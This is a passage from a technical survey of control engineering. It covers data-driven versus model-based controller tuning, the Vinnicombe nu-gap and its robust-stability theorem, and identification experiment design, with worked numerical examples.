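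Research in reinforcement learning, which also tunes controllers by trial, has compared methods with and without a model. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) used the linear quadratic regulator, where the plant is linear and the cost quadratic, as a test case. He concluded that model-free methods are considerably less effective there than simple model-based ones, both in theory and in practice, and found the same pattern in some nonlinear cases. Stephen Tu and Recht later studied families of linear-quadratic problems where the gap between the two approaches grows with the number of states and inputs.

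A one-parameter case shows where the data go. The plant is y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t) + e(t), the controller is u = −ky, and the cost is the variance of y, so the best gain is 0.5. Suppose k is already close to that, and the engineer knows how far to move k for a given slope. After N samples in total, the expected excess cost of the improved gain is about

- 1/N if the engineer estimates the remaining correlation between successive outputs by regression,
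- 10/N with IFT, mostly because of the disturbance in the second experiment, and
- 12.5/N if the engineer runs gains 0.2 above and 0.2 below the current one and compares only the two measured costs.

The third method is the crudest form of policy search. A later section returns to policy-gradient learning, a more refined form. The regression does better because it uses every transition to learn about the plant, but this advantage depends entirely on the plant being first-order. Recht reports the opposing view that a good policy is often easier to find than a general-purpose model.

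### Predictive control from recorded trajectories

Data-driven predictive control is a more recent family of methods that can still plan under constraints. Model predictive control (MPC) normally optimises future inputs with a fitted model, and these methods use recorded data instead. They rely on a 2005 result known as Willems' fundamental lemma, which *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states for a noise-free linear plant with n states and m inputs. If the input varies enough and the record has at least (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 samples, every trajectory of length L that the plant can produce is a weighted sum of windows of length L cut from that single record.

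For the plant in the VRFT example and L = 2, five samples are enough. Starting from rest, the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5. One window has inputs (1, 0) and outputs (0, 1), and the next has inputs (0, 0) and outputs (1, 0.5). Suppose the output is now 2 and the engineer wants to predict the effect of applying −1. Twice the second window minus the first has inputs (−1, 0) and outputs (2, 0), so the output will go to zero. The plant equation gives the same result, 0.5 · 2 − 1 = 0. The controller searches over the weights on the windows for the best plan that satisfies the limits on u and y. Without noise, it finds the same plan as MPC with a perfect model.

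Noise breaks this equivalence. If a sensor error makes one window read inputs (0, 0) and outputs (0, 0.01), the controller can put a weight of 100 on that window and predict that the output will rise to 1 with zero input. With enough noisy windows, it can predict any output for any input. Practical versions therefore penalize large weights.

The penalty determines how the direct method compares with the indirect one, which fits a model first. Suppose an input u has the effect u + e on the output, where e is a random disturbance of variance 0.25, and the recorded inputs have variance 1. The controller's target is an effect of 1.

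- The indirect method estimates the gain by regression, finds it to be 1, and applies u = 1.
- The direct method with a small penalty on the squared weights applies u = 0.8. The cheapest combination of windows splits the desired effect in proportion to the two variances, so the plan counts on past disturbances to supply the other 0.2. On average the real effect is 0.8, and a longer record does not help.
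- If the penalty applies only to the part of the weights that combines past disturbances, and is large, the direct method applies u = 1 and coincides with the indirect one.

VRFT has the same weakness. With this disturbance added to the plant in its example, an unfiltered fit also makes both controller coefficients 20 per cent too small, because the fit predicts the input from the noisy output. Carè and colleagues correct this with instrumental variables, signals that share the plant's response but not its noise. These can come from repeating the experiment with the same input. If only the plant's gain is unknown, the resulting controller gain has 2.5 times the variance of the one from a model fitted to both records. They can also come from simulating the output with a rough model fitted to the data. In the same case, this gives exactly the gain designed from the fitted model, so the corrected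 direct method becomes an indirect one.

These calculations favour the indirect method, but they all assume a correct model structure. In the fast design, the one-parameter model cannot represent the plant, and tuning on the real loop gives less than half the cost of alternating between model and controller. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the source of the model error. If noise is the main problem, fitting a model first uses the data better. If the structure is wrong and the engineer cannot enlarge it, tuning the controller on the achieved cost avoids the resulting bias but requires more experiments.

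*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that each family of methods currently offers. Linear regression followed by robust control or MPC offers robust stability, robust constraint satisfaction and bounds on the model coefficients. Data-driven predictive control also offers stability and constraint satisfaction, subject to error bounds that depend on the noise level, and requires, among other things, a suitably tuned penalty. Model-free reinforcement learning has no guarantees of its own. Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a few controller parameters from a handful of hardware runs, is the closest modern relative of IFT in the list. Its guarantees come from the chosen controller structure, and some versions restrict the trials to settings that are likely to be safe.

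## The Vinnicombe nu-gap: a distance between models under feedback

The delay example in the previous section showed why an engineer needs to check a new controller before connecting it. A plant model makes this check possible, but the model is inexact, so the engineer has to know how large its error can be before a controller that works on the model fails on the plant. The ordinary error between the frequency responses of the plant and the model is not a reliable measure of this. In the opening section, an infinite error did no harm in the first example, and a barely visible error made the loop unstable in another.

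In the early 1990s, Glenn Vinnicombe of Cambridge University introduced a distance between linear systems to address this question. It is called the Vinnicombe metric or the nu-gap.

### The chordal distance

Let P1 and P2 be two systems, for example a model and a plant. At each frequency their responses are two complex numbers, and the chordal distance between them is

κ = |P1 − P2| / (√(1 + |P1|²) · √(1 + |P2|²)).

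Åström and Murray explain the formula geometrically in the chapter *Robust Performance* of their textbook *Feedback Systems*. A sphere of diameter 1 sits on the complex plane, touching it at the origin, and a straight line connects each of the two numbers to the sphere's north pole. The chordal distance is the length of the chord between the two points where these lines cross the sphere.

Large numbers project to points near the north pole and small ones to points near the south pole. Gains of 100 and 200 are therefore only 0.005 apart, and gains of 0.01 and 0.02 are 0.01 apart, but gains of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart. With a controller of gain 1, the plant's gain is 1 at the crossover frequency, so the distance is most sensitive around crossover, where the fitting criterion also required the most accuracy.

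### Why the largest distance is not enough

The nu-gap between two systems is the largest chordal distance between them over all frequencies if they pass a further test, and 1 if they fail it.

The pair k/(s + 1) and k/(s − 1) shows why the test is necessary. The first system is stable and the second is not. Their chordal distance is largest at zero frequency, where it equals 2k/(1 + k²), which is about 0.02 for both k = 100 and k = 0.01. With k = 100, a controller of gain 1 stabilises both systems. With k = 0.01, the same controller keeps the first system stable but is too weak to stabilise the second.

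The test compares two functions,

f1(s) = 1 + P1(s)P1(−s) and f2(s) = 1 + P2(s)P1(−s),

which must have the same number of zeros in the right half of the complex plane. In the example, f1 always has one such zero. The zeros of f2 are 1 + k and 1 − k, so f2 has one in the right half-plane if k exceeds 1 and two if k is smaller. The nu-gap is therefore 0.02 for k = 100 and 1 for k = 0.01. Engineers call this the winding-number condition, because they can also check it by counting how often the curve of f2 winds around the origin as the frequency varies, with a correction if P1 and P2 have different numbers of unstable poles.

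### The stability margin and the theorem

The nu-gap is useful because of its relation to a particular stability margin. For a stable loop with one input and one output, the margin b(P, C) is the smallest value over frequency of

|1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²) · √(1 + |C|²)),

and for an unstable loop it is 0. It always lies between 0 and 1. An equivalent definition uses the four closed-loop responses from disturbances at the controller's input and output to the plant's output and input. Arranged in a two-by-two matrix T(P, C), they have a largest gain over frequency, and b is one divided by that gain.

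Dividing the numerator and denominator by |C| shows that b is also a chordal distance, the smallest between P and −1/C across frequencies. A loop is on the edge of instability when 1 + PC is zero at some frequency, where P equals −1/C. So b measures how close the plant comes, on the sphere, to the point where the loop would lose stability.

Vinnicombe's theorem then takes a simple form. If a controller C has a margin b(P1, C) greater than the nu-gap δ between P1 and P2, it also stabilises P2. On a sphere of diameter 1, the arc that belongs to a chord of length d has length arcsin d. Arcs obey the triangle inequality, so P2 is at least as far from −1/C as P1 is, minus the arc between P1 and P2:

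arcsin b(P2, C) ≥ arcsin b(P1, C) − arcsin δ.

This bound rules out any frequency at which P2 meets −1/C, and the winding-number condition ensures that the loop with P2 is stable. The bound also gives the margin left when P2 replaces P1. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009) trace this question back to the theory of the older gap metric, which George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary proposed in 1980.

The theorem has a converse. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, state that every controller whose margin for P1 exceeds β stabilises P2 if and only if the nu-gap is at most β, where β is a margin that some controller can achieve for P1. If the nu-gap is larger than β, some controller with a margin above β does not stabilise P2. No smaller distance could therefore support the same guarantee, and Vinnicombe (1993), in *Frequency domain uncertainty and the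 graph topology*, describes his metric as the smallest for which the robust stabilisation result holds. The gap metric is never smaller than the nu-gap, so it can give fewer guarantees but never more.

However, a large nu-gap does not prove that a particular controller will fail, because the converse concerns the worst controller with a given margin, which may not be the one the engineer designed.

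The distance also limits the change in performance, provided that T measures performance. By the identity from the opening section, the gain of T(P1, C) − T(P2, C) at each frequency is κ divided by the product of the chordal distances from −1/C to P1 and to P2. The gain therefore never exceeds δ/(b(P1, C) · b(P2, C)).

### Two pairs under unit feedback

Åström and Murray compare the system 100/(s + 1) with two others, each time with a controller of gain 1. JuliaControl's software tutorial *When are two systems similar?* computes the distances for the same systems.

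| | 100/(s − 1) | 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) |
|---|---|---|
| Step response compared with 100/(s + 1) | Grows without limit instead of settling at 100 | Almost identical |
| Largest gain of the difference | Infinite | 4.84 |
| Nu-gap from 100/(s + 1) | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Loop with unit feedback | Stable | Unstable |

The loop with 100/(s + 1) has a margin of 0.707, which is close to the best possible because no controller gives this system a margin above 0.711. In the first pair, the nu-gap of 0.02 is far below the loop's margin, so the theorem guarantees that the same controller stabilises the unstable system. The arcsine bound gives the unstable system's loop a margin of at least 0.693, and the actual margin is 0.700. The two closed loops, 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), are almost the same.

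The second pair has the form of Skelton's slow lag with neglected fast dynamics, which here are lags of 0.025 seconds. The chordal distance peaks at about 66 rad/s, where the model has a gain of 1.5 and a phase lag of 89 degrees, while the plant has a gain of 0.41 and a phase lag of 207 degrees. The nu-gap exceeds the margin, so the theorem does not guarantee stability, and the loop is in fact unstable.

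Åström and Murray print 0.98 for this nu-gap, but their formula gives 0.89, as does JuliaControl. The conclusion is the same either way. They also report that Vinnicombe recommends keeping the nu-gap below 1/3 for reasonable robustness.

### Choosing a scale

The chordal distance is most sensitive at a gain of 1, and a change of units can move any plant's gain to 1 at any chosen frequency. The nu-gap therefore depends on how the engineer scales the signals.

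For the second pair, JuliaControl notes that reducing the controller gain from 1 to 0.2 gives the plant with the extra lags a well-damped response, with a phase margin of 47 degrees. But the margin b of 100/(s + 1) with this controller is only 0.21, well below the nu-gap of 0.89, so the theorem does not guarantee stability even though the controller works. Moving the factor 0.2 from the controller into both systems changes the controller gain to 1, the margin to 0.71 and the nu-gap to 0.52. The theorem now guarantees stability with a remaining margin of at least 0.23, and the actual margin is 0.34.

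The integrator 1/s, the absurd model from the opening section, behaves the same way. The plant was 1/(s + 1) and the controller had gain K. If we move K into both the model and the plant, the margin for the model is 0.71 for every K, and the nu-gap between K/s and K/(s + 1) is 1/√(1 + K²).

| K | Nu-gap | Largest difference between the two closed loops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
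| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.91 |

The nu-gap is thus consistent with the earlier conclusion about 1/s, but only because the scaling includes the controller gain. Without scaling, the nu-gap is 0.71 for every controller.

In practice, engineers choose a frequency-dependent weight W so that WP has the loop gain they want, design a controller for WP, and then include W in the final controller. The circular dependence between model and controller remains but is weaker, since the engineer needs only a rough idea of the intended loop gain, not the controller itself.

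### Checking a controller before connecting it

The alternating schemes of the 1990s needed a rule for how far the controller could move in one round. Gevers lists papers by Bitmead, Gevers and Partanen (1997), Anderson, Bombois, Gevers and Kulcsár (1998), and Bitmead, Anderson, Gevers and Kammer (2000) among the work that established the need for caution.

The nu-gap provides such a rule because the formula for b is symmetric in the plant and the controller. If the current controller C1 stabilises the real plant G0 with margin b(G0, C1), then any controller C2 whose nu-gap from C1 is smaller than that margin also stabilises the plant. The engineer knows both controllers exactly, so the gap between them can be computed. The engineer can estimate the margin by adding test signals to the loop that is already running, without first choosing a simple plant model.

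Suppose the plant is 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) and the current controller has a gain of 0.2. With gains measured relative to the current one, the margin is 0.34. A controller g times as strong has a nu-gap of |g − 1|/√(2(1 + g²)) from the current controller, which stays below 0.34 up to g = 2.1. The loop becomes unstable at g = 4.2, so the rule is cautious but still allows the gain to double. After that doubling, the loop is closer to instability, so the margin falls to 0.18 and the next increase can be at most a factor of 1.4.

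The nu-gap obeys the triangle inequality, so when the engineer also refits the model, the nu-gap between the old and new models limits how close both can be to the plant. If two successive models are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the plant. The engineer cannot tell which one from this comparison, and two models that are close together may both be far from the plant.

A small nu-gap also does not mean that the engineer can safely change gradually from one controller to the next. The theorem covers only the final controller, so a gradual change needs a check at every intermediate setting. In *Not all Vinnicombe metric neighbourhoods are homotopically connected*, Anderson and Brinsmead (2002) constructed two transfer functions that are close in the nu-gap, yet every continuous path between them leaves the neighbourhood of the first. This counterexample does not establish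 how often the problem occurs with ordinary controllers.

### Costs and constraints outside the margin

The rule protects only stability, like the test that Zang and colleagues ran before connecting a controller. It too would have accepted the first refit of the fast design, because the nu-gap between the two controllers is 0.067, below the real loop's margin of about 0.19. That refit raised the tracking cost by almost half.

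Limits on signals also need separate treatment. In the first pair above, a reference of 1 makes the two closed loops settle at 0.990 and 1.010. If the output must never exceed 1, the first loop is acceptable and the second violates the limit, although the nu-gap between the two systems is only 0.02.

The nu-gap is also a worst-case measure in two ways. Its value is the largest chordal distance between model and plant over all frequencies, and the theorem covers every controller with a sufficient margin. An engineer who has already chosen a controller C can use a less conservative test, which compares the model's chordal distance to the plant with its distance to −1/C at each frequency. If the first distance is smaller at every frequency and the winding-number condition holds, the loop is stable, even if the largest value of the first exceeds the smallest value of the second.

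The nu-gap treats model error as a joint perturbation of the plant's numerator and denominator. An engineer who knows more about the form of the error can use a different distance. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006) developed a general procedure that computes a distance for other error structures, together with a stability condition and a bound on the loss of performance. Brinsmead (2002) points out that the winding-number condition is inherently a linear concept, so an extension to nonlinear plants has to replace it. A later section covers these extensions.

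### Fitting a model in the nu-gap

An engineer can also use the chordal distance as the fitting criterion. For small errors it is close to |G0 − Ĝ|/(1 + |Ĝ|²), so a prediction-error fit approximates this criterion if the prefilter makes the weight in the bias integral proportional to 1/(1 + |Ĝ|²)², with both systems scaled as above. This weight plays the role of |C S0 Ŝ|² but depends on neither the unknown plant nor the future controller, so the engineer can compute it from a preliminary model. It suits controllers with a good margin in general rather than one specific controller. Like any least-squares fit, this one can still miss a narrow resonance.

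The nu-gap would have separated the two first-order fits in the section on the fitting criterion, where the output-error model led to a stable loop and the ARX model to an unstable one. With the controller gain absorbed into the plant and models, both designs have a stability margin of about 0.7 on their own model. The nu-gap between model and plant is about 0.46 for the output-error model with its gain of 27, and above 0.8 for the ARX model with its gain of 490. Computing these gaps requires the true plant, which an engineer does not have.

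### Estimating the nu-gap from experiments

Guerrero and colleagues estimate the nu-gap between a plant and a model without fitting a new model, for systems with one input and one output. They wrote that they knew of no earlier data-driven method for this metric. Their procedure repeats an experiment and changes the input each time:

1. Apply an input, random at first, to the plant and to the model, and record both outputs.
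2. Compute the spectra of the input and the two outputs.
3. Multiply the input spectrum at each frequency by the difference between the two responses there, normalised as in the chordal distance.
4. Turn the result into a new input signal of unit size and repeat.

Each round strengthens the input at the frequencies where the two systems differ most, so the input gradually concentrates on the frequency that determines the nu-gap. The nu-gap estimate is the size of the signal before the last rescaling. The procedure checks the winding-number condition with data from the first ten rounds, because later inputs cover too few frequencies.

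They tested it in simulations of heavy-duty gas turbines, with fuel valve position as the input and generated power as the output. In the first case, the model came from a 162-megawatt turbine and the plant was a simulated 172-megawatt unit. The estimate, averaged over 100 simulations with measurement noise, settled near the true nu-gap of 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. A controller whose stability margin with the model exceeds that value would also stabilise the simulated unit.

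In the second case, an operator has tuned the valve controller on one turbine, General Electric's Frame 9F, and wants to reuse it on a smaller one, the Frame 6F. The nu-gap between the two was 0.3323, just inside Vinnicombe's limit of 1/3, and the estimate took about 100 rounds to settle. Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the controller may well work on the Frame 6F, but add that a formal guarantee would require its margin on the Frame 9F to exceed 0.3323.

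The third case tested the winding-number check. The second system was the first with its gain multiplied by 1.8 and one extra sample of delay. The largest chordal distance was 0.93, but the check found that the winding numbers didn't match after ten rounds, so the procedure stopped and set the nu-gap to 1. The check compares only encirclements, which is correct for two stable systems. Without a correction for unstable poles, the procedure would return 1 instead of 0.02 for a pair such as 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1).

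Each round of the experiments uses 9,000 samples taken 0.05 seconds apart, or 7.5 minutes of data, so 60 rounds take 7.5 hours and 100 rounds take 12.5 hours on each turbine. Stopping early is risky because, without noise, the estimate approaches the nu-gap from below, so an early value makes the two systems look closer than they are. The analysis assumes noise-free data, and the method does not give a confidence bound. An engineer who compares the estimate with a controller's margin therefore has good evidence of stability, but not the guarantee that the theorem gives for the exact nu-gap.

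*Probabilistic robustness in the gap metric* (Renganathan, 2025) and *Distance Between Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) extend the idea of a distance between systems to the case where the systems themselves are random.

Prediction-error identification can also account for noise by supplying an uncertainty set. The engineer can then compute the worst-case nu-gap, the largest distance from the nominal model to any model in the set, and compare it with the controller's margin. According to Gevers and colleagues, a smaller worst-case nu-gap means more controllers stabilise the whole set, so it is a natural quantity to minimise when designing the experiment.

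## Uncertainty sets and experiments designed for the controller

The same fit produces both the model and the uncertainty set over which the worst-case nu-gap is computed. The set's shape depends on the experiment, so the engineer can choose an experiment that produces a set suited to the controller.

### From a fit to a set of models

Suppose the model structure contains the plant, so that there is a true parameter vector θ0 with d entries. With a long record, the estimate θ̂ is close to normally distributed around θ0. Its covariance matrix P shrinks like 1/N, and the engineer can estimate P from the same data. With a chosen probability, θ0 then lies in the ellipsoid

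(θ − θ̂)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − θ̂) < χ².

The number χ² comes from the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. At 95 per cent probability, it is 3.84 for one parameter and 9.49 for four. The ellipsoid is long in the directions that the data determine poorly.

Each θ in the ellipsoid gives a transfer function G(z, θ), and these transfer functions form the uncertainty set. At each frequency, their responses fill a small region of the complex plane around the model's response. The uncertainty sets of 1980s robust control theory, which Gevers calls "God-given", also consisted of such regions, for example a disc at each frequency.

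Discs drawn around the regions from the fit include many plants that the ellipsoid excludes, because a low-order model's errors at different frequencies are linked. If an engineer applied the older theory to these discs, the controller would have to work for all of those extra plants too. Bombois, Gevers and their co-authors therefore worked with the ellipsoid directly. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for a given controller to stabilise every model in the set, and a way to compute the controller's worst performance over the set.

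Gevers noted in 2005 that researchers had made good progress on tools for checking a given controller but still had few results on robust design, the search for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over the set.

The ellipsoid accounts only for variance error. If the model is simpler than the plant, the engineer also has to account for bias error, either by treating it as random or by fitting a full-order model and comparing the simple model with it.

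### The limit-gain experiment

Gevers shows how much the experiment matters with a simulated plant,

y(t) = 1.4y(t−1) − 0.45y(t−2) + u(t−1) + 0.25u(t−2) + e(t),

where e is white noise of variance 1. The controller is u = r − Cy, and the loop is stable for positive gains C below 2.2. The engineer knows the model structure but not the four coefficients, and wants the largest gain that stabilises every model in the 95 per cent ellipsoid. Gevers simulated 1,000 samples at a time and repeated each experiment 100 times. With a white input of variance 1 in open loop, the certified gain averaged 1.36, with a variance of 0.12 between runs. With a controller of gain 1 running and a white reference of variance 18.38, it averaged 2.04, with a variance of 0.02.

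The stability condition helps explain why. Near the limit, the closed loop has a complex pair of poles whose product is a₂ + Cb₂, where a₂ = 0.45 and b₂ = 0.25, and it loses stability when this product reaches 1. The certificate therefore depends on how accurately the data determine one combination of two parameters. A 95 per cent ellipsoid in four parameters extends 3.08 standard errors in every direction, so the certified gain is the largest C for which the estimate of a₂ + Cb₂ plus 3.08 of its standard errors stays below 1. This is cautious because, by large-sample theory, the certified gain would exceed the true limit in about one run in a thousand, not one in twenty.

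The same theory allows a comparison with experiments that Gevers did not run. All rows assume 1,000 samples.

| Experiment | Input variance | Output variance | Standard error of a₂ + 2.2b₂ | Certified gain, theory | Certified gain, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, white input | 1 | 47 | 0.075 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| Gain 1 running, white reference | 65 | 47 | 0.012 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| Open loop, white input | 65 | 1,890 | 0.011 | 2.08 | – |
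| Open loop, sine wave at 1.98 rad per sample | 138 | 47 | 0.006 | 2.12 | – |

The theory predicts better results than the simulations show, especially in open loop, but gives the same ranking. Gevers chose the reference so that both of his experiments had the same output variance. The closed-loop experiment then had 65 times the input variance of the open-loop one, because feedback limited the output variance while the test signal was stronger. With equal input variance, open loop does just as well, but its output variance is much larger.

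The last row uses a sine wave at the frequency where the loop would begin to oscillate. The plant's gain there is only 1/2.2, so the engineer can apply a strong input without disturbing the output much. For the same output variance, this open-loop experiment gives a smaller standard error than the closed-loop one. If the input variance is limited to 1 instead, no open-loop signal can bring the standard error below 0.070, which is hardly better than white noise achieves. So the value of a designed input depends on which signal the plant's operators need to limit.

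### The loss to expect from a fit

The control objective enters experiment design through a short calculation. Let J(θ) be the cost on the real plant of the controller designed from parameters θ. This cost is lowest at θ0, where its slope is zero, so for small errors

J(θ̂) − J(θ0) ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ0)ᵀJ″(θ̂ − θ0),

where J″ is the matrix of second derivatives at θ0. Averaging over the noise gives

expected loss ≈ tr(WP), with W = ½J″,

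where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. P describes what the experiment leaves uncertain, and W describes how much each kind of error costs.

The minimum variance example from the section on closed-loop data has this form. Its controller gain is c/b, with b = 1 and c = 0.8, and the expected loss is 1/0.36 times the variance of (error in c) − 0.8 · (error in b). With the open-loop standard error of 0.060 for b, the formula gives the loss of 0.0074 in that section's table. The limit-gain problem also has this form, because the variance of a₂ + 2.2b₂ equals tr(WP) for a W that gives zero weight to the other two parameters.

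Experiment designers in the 1970s minimised det P or tr P, which depend on the accuracy of every parameter, whether or not that accuracy affects the controller's performance.

### Why the design problem is convex

In open loop, the engineer can influence P only through the length of the record and the input spectrum Φu. The dependence on Φu is simple for the inverse of P, the information matrix M. In the notation of Gevers and colleagues, but with the factor N written out,

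M = P⁻¹ = N · [ (1/2πλ0) ∫ FuFu\* Φu dω + (1/2π) ∫ FeFe\* dω ],

where Fu is the derivative of G with respect to the parameters divided by H, Fe is the same for H, and λ0 is the variance of the white noise. Data are informative about a parameter if a change in it changes the predicted output. These changes are filtered versions of the input and the noise, and M collects their average products. Average power adds up over frequencies, so doubling the input power in some band doubles the information from that band. M is therefore linear in Φu, apart from a constant that comes from the noise.

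P itself is not linear in Φu, but the following problem has the same solution as minimising tr(WP):

minimise tr X, subject to the matrix [X, W^½ ; W^½, M] having no negative eigenvalues.

With a single parameter, the condition reduces to X ≥ W/M, so the smallest X is WP. The objective is linear in X and the constraint is linear in X and M, so the programme is convex and every local minimum is global. Interior-point methods could solve such programmes efficiently from the 1990s on.

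A spectrum has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so the engineer needs a finite description of it. One option is a truncated series, Φu = Σ cₖcos(kω), constrained to be positive. It allows a separate power limit at each frequency, but truncation loses some performance. The other option, which Martin Zarrop introduced in the 1970s, optimises a finite number of weighted averages of the spectrum, called moments. For many criteria, M depends on the spectrum only through these moments, so this option loses no performance, but it cannot impose limits at individual frequencies. The early theory also showed that a sum of at most d(d+1)/2 + 1 sine waves is always enough.

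With a fixed controller running, M is linear in the spectrum of the test signal. The engineer can also optimise the controller and the test signal together. M stays linear if the optimisation variables are the input spectrum and the cross-spectrum between input and noise, and the engineer then computes the controller from these.

### Designing for the worst case

tr(WP) is an average, while robust control needs a guarantee for the whole uncertainty set. In 2003 Roland Hildebrand and Gevers solved the first open-loop problem that used the ellipsoid directly for this purpose. As Gevers and Bombois, in *Input Design*, state it, the problem is to choose the input spectrum, under a limit on total input power, that minimises the worst-case nu-gap from the identified model to the uncertainty set. Hildebrand and Gevers used Zarrop's moments, so they did not have to approximate the spectrum or the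 mapping from parameters to transfer functions, and the best input is again a sum of sine waves.

This criterion suits an engineer who has not yet settled on a control objective, since it keeps many controllers available. Gevers mentions the criticism that a larger set of admissible controllers may not make a satisfactory one easier to find. The alternative is to require one particular controller to perform almost as well on the worst model in the uncertainty set as on the nominal model, but then the quality of the uncertainty set depends on that controller. The limit-gain problem uses this second criterion.

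In 2004, Bombois and co-authors reversed the problem with "least costly" identification, in which the engineer first sets the performance that the new controller must achieve on every model in the uncertainty set, then looks for the cheapest experiment that makes this possible. Gevers asks, "Why do more work than is needed?", and cites a common estimate that model development accounts for 75 per cent of the cost of an advanced control project.

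The cost can be the length of the record or the disturbance that the test signal causes in normal operation. With the existing controller Cid running, a test signal r adds G0Sidr to the output and Sidr to the input. The cost of the disturbance is a weighted sum of the powers of these two signals, which is linear in the spectrum of r, so the problem remains convex. The noise circulating in the loop also carries information, so if Cid is complex enough, the engineer can reach any accuracy without a test signal by recording for long enough. Least costly design quantifies this trade-off between time and disturbance.

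### Measured savings

Barenthin, Jansson and Hjalmarsson (2005), in *Applications of Mixed H2 and H∞ Input Design in Identification*, compared such designs with white-noise inputs. They required the relative model error, weighted by the intended closed-loop response, to stay below 0.1 at every frequency for 95 per cent of the estimated models, and looked for the lowest-power input that achieved this. Their first plant is a slow process with a rise time of 227 seconds, sampled every 10 seconds. A design based on the true plant needed 500 samples, or less than an hour and a half, while white noise of the same power needed about ten times as many, or almost 14 hours.

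Because the true plant is unknown in practice, Barenthin and colleagues also tested a two-step version. They fitted a first model to 300 samples collected with a pseudorandom binary input, which switches between two levels and resembles white noise, then used that model to design the input for another 500 samples. In 1,000 simulations, 98.3 per cent of the final models met the requirement. A purely pseudorandom input of the same power needed 3,600 samples to reach 96.4 per cent. The two-step experiment took two and a quarter hours instead of ten, about a 4.5-fold reduction, compared with the ideal tenfold.

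The second plant, a flexible transmission with sharp resonances, is fast, so the aim was to save input power. The pseudorandom input needed six times as much power as the two-step design to produce equally good models. Both fell slightly short of the target, with 91.8 and 92.3 per cent of the models meeting the requirement.

The savings are large only compared with inputs that spread their power evenly over frequency. A process engineer who already concentrates the input below the intended bandwidth would save less.

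### The best experiment depends on the plant

Fu, Fe and W all depend on θ0, so the engineer must know the plant to design the best experiment for identifying it. In the limit-gain example, the sine wave's frequency, 1.98 rad per sample, follows from the true coefficients. If the engineer sets it 10 per cent too low, at 1.78, and keeps the output variance the same, the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.011, and the advantage over the closed-loop experiment nearly disappears.

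Barenthin and colleagues got a much worse result on the flexible transmission when they started from an inaccurate model. The design concentrated the input power around the model's first resonance, and only 23 of 100 identified models met the requirement, instead of the intended 95. They suggest that the two-step design had worked because its pseudorandom first stage excited the resonances that mattered. An optimised input covers a narrow frequency band, so it is more fragile than white noise when the first model misplaces an important feature.

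One remedy, suggested in the 1970s, is to average the criterion over a prior distribution for θ0. In robust experiment design, the input must be satisfactory for every θ0 in a set of candidates. Adaptive design updates the estimate and the input spectrum throughout the experiment. The simplest adaptive scheme, the two-step design, resembles the two-stage scheme of Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne.

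These designs all assume that the model structure contains the plant. When it does not, the choice of input also affects the bias. Hjalmarsson pointed out that the input should then excite only the dynamics that the model has to capture, so that mismatch elsewhere does not affect the fit. In the limit-gain example, a model fitted mainly to the sine wave at the critical frequency has nearly the correct response there, so it predicts nearly the correct limit even if it is wrong at other frequencies.

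### Guarantees for finite data

The formula tr(WP) is a large-sample approximation, so it doesn't establish how much data is needed or whether another procedure could do better. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, addressed both questions for linear systems and a broad class of decision problems that includes the linear quadratic regulator. They derived lower bounds on the difficulty of a particular task on a particular plant, then constructed an exploration algorithm based on experiment design and proved that it matches these bounds up to constant factors after a finite time. They also proved that exploring for the task beats exploring without regard to it in several regulator examples.

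They also found that certainty equivalence is optimal in the same sense, but uncertainty sets are still needed. In the limit-gain problem, an engineer who used the estimated limit as the gain would destabilise the plant in about half of all runs, however long the record. The quadratic loss behind tr(WP) applies only when the best controller lies in the interior of the stable region, where small errors add little loss. At a stability limit or a hard constraint, the loss jumps, and a small error on the wrong side is as bad as a large one.

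Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, extended the theory to nonlinear plants of the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); φ) + w(t),

where f is a known function with unknown parameters φ, the noise w is Gaussian, and the learner measures the full state x. The learner explores for N episodes at no cost and then has to propose a control policy. Their algorithm, ALCOI, is a two-step design:

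1. Run an initial policy for a fraction γ of the episodes and fit φ by nonlinear least squares.
2. From this estimate, compute H, the second derivatives of the control cost with respect to φ, and choose the exploration policy that minimises tr(H·F⁻¹), where F is the information that one episode provides.
3. Run a mixture of the initial policy and the new one for the remaining episodes, fit φ again, and design the final policy by certainty equivalence.

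The theorem assumes that f, the costs and the policies are smooth, that the initial policy is informative enough to identify φ, even if only slowly, and that some available policy makes F invertible. With probability 1 − δ, the excess cost is at most a constant factor times the value of tr(H·F⁻¹)/N under the best exploration policy. If H is not positive definite, the bound uses H plus a small multiple of the identity. This bound falls as 1/N, as in the linear theory.

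The theorem gives a guarantee for the two-step answer to circularity, with a factor of 1 + 4γ in the bound to account for the initial stage. The constant also contains 2 + 4 log(4/δ), which is about 19.5 for a probability of 95 per cent. The bound holds only once N exceeds a polynomial in the problem's constants, which Lee and colleagues did not try to make small. So the theorem establishes the right rate and the right quantity to minimise, but an engineer could not use it to decide how many episodes to run.

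The illustrative experiment for ALCOI has a two-dimensional state and dynamics with four unknown bumps, centred five units from the origin in the four main directions. Each episode lasts ten steps with limited input energy. The task is to hold the state at (5.5, 0), next to one of the bumps, so the controller needs an accurate position for that bump alone. Random inputs rarely take the state there. A design that minimises tr(F⁻¹) weights all parameters equally, so it visits all four bumps. ALCOI explores mostly near the relevant one, and over 100 runs it had the lowest average excess cost throughout.

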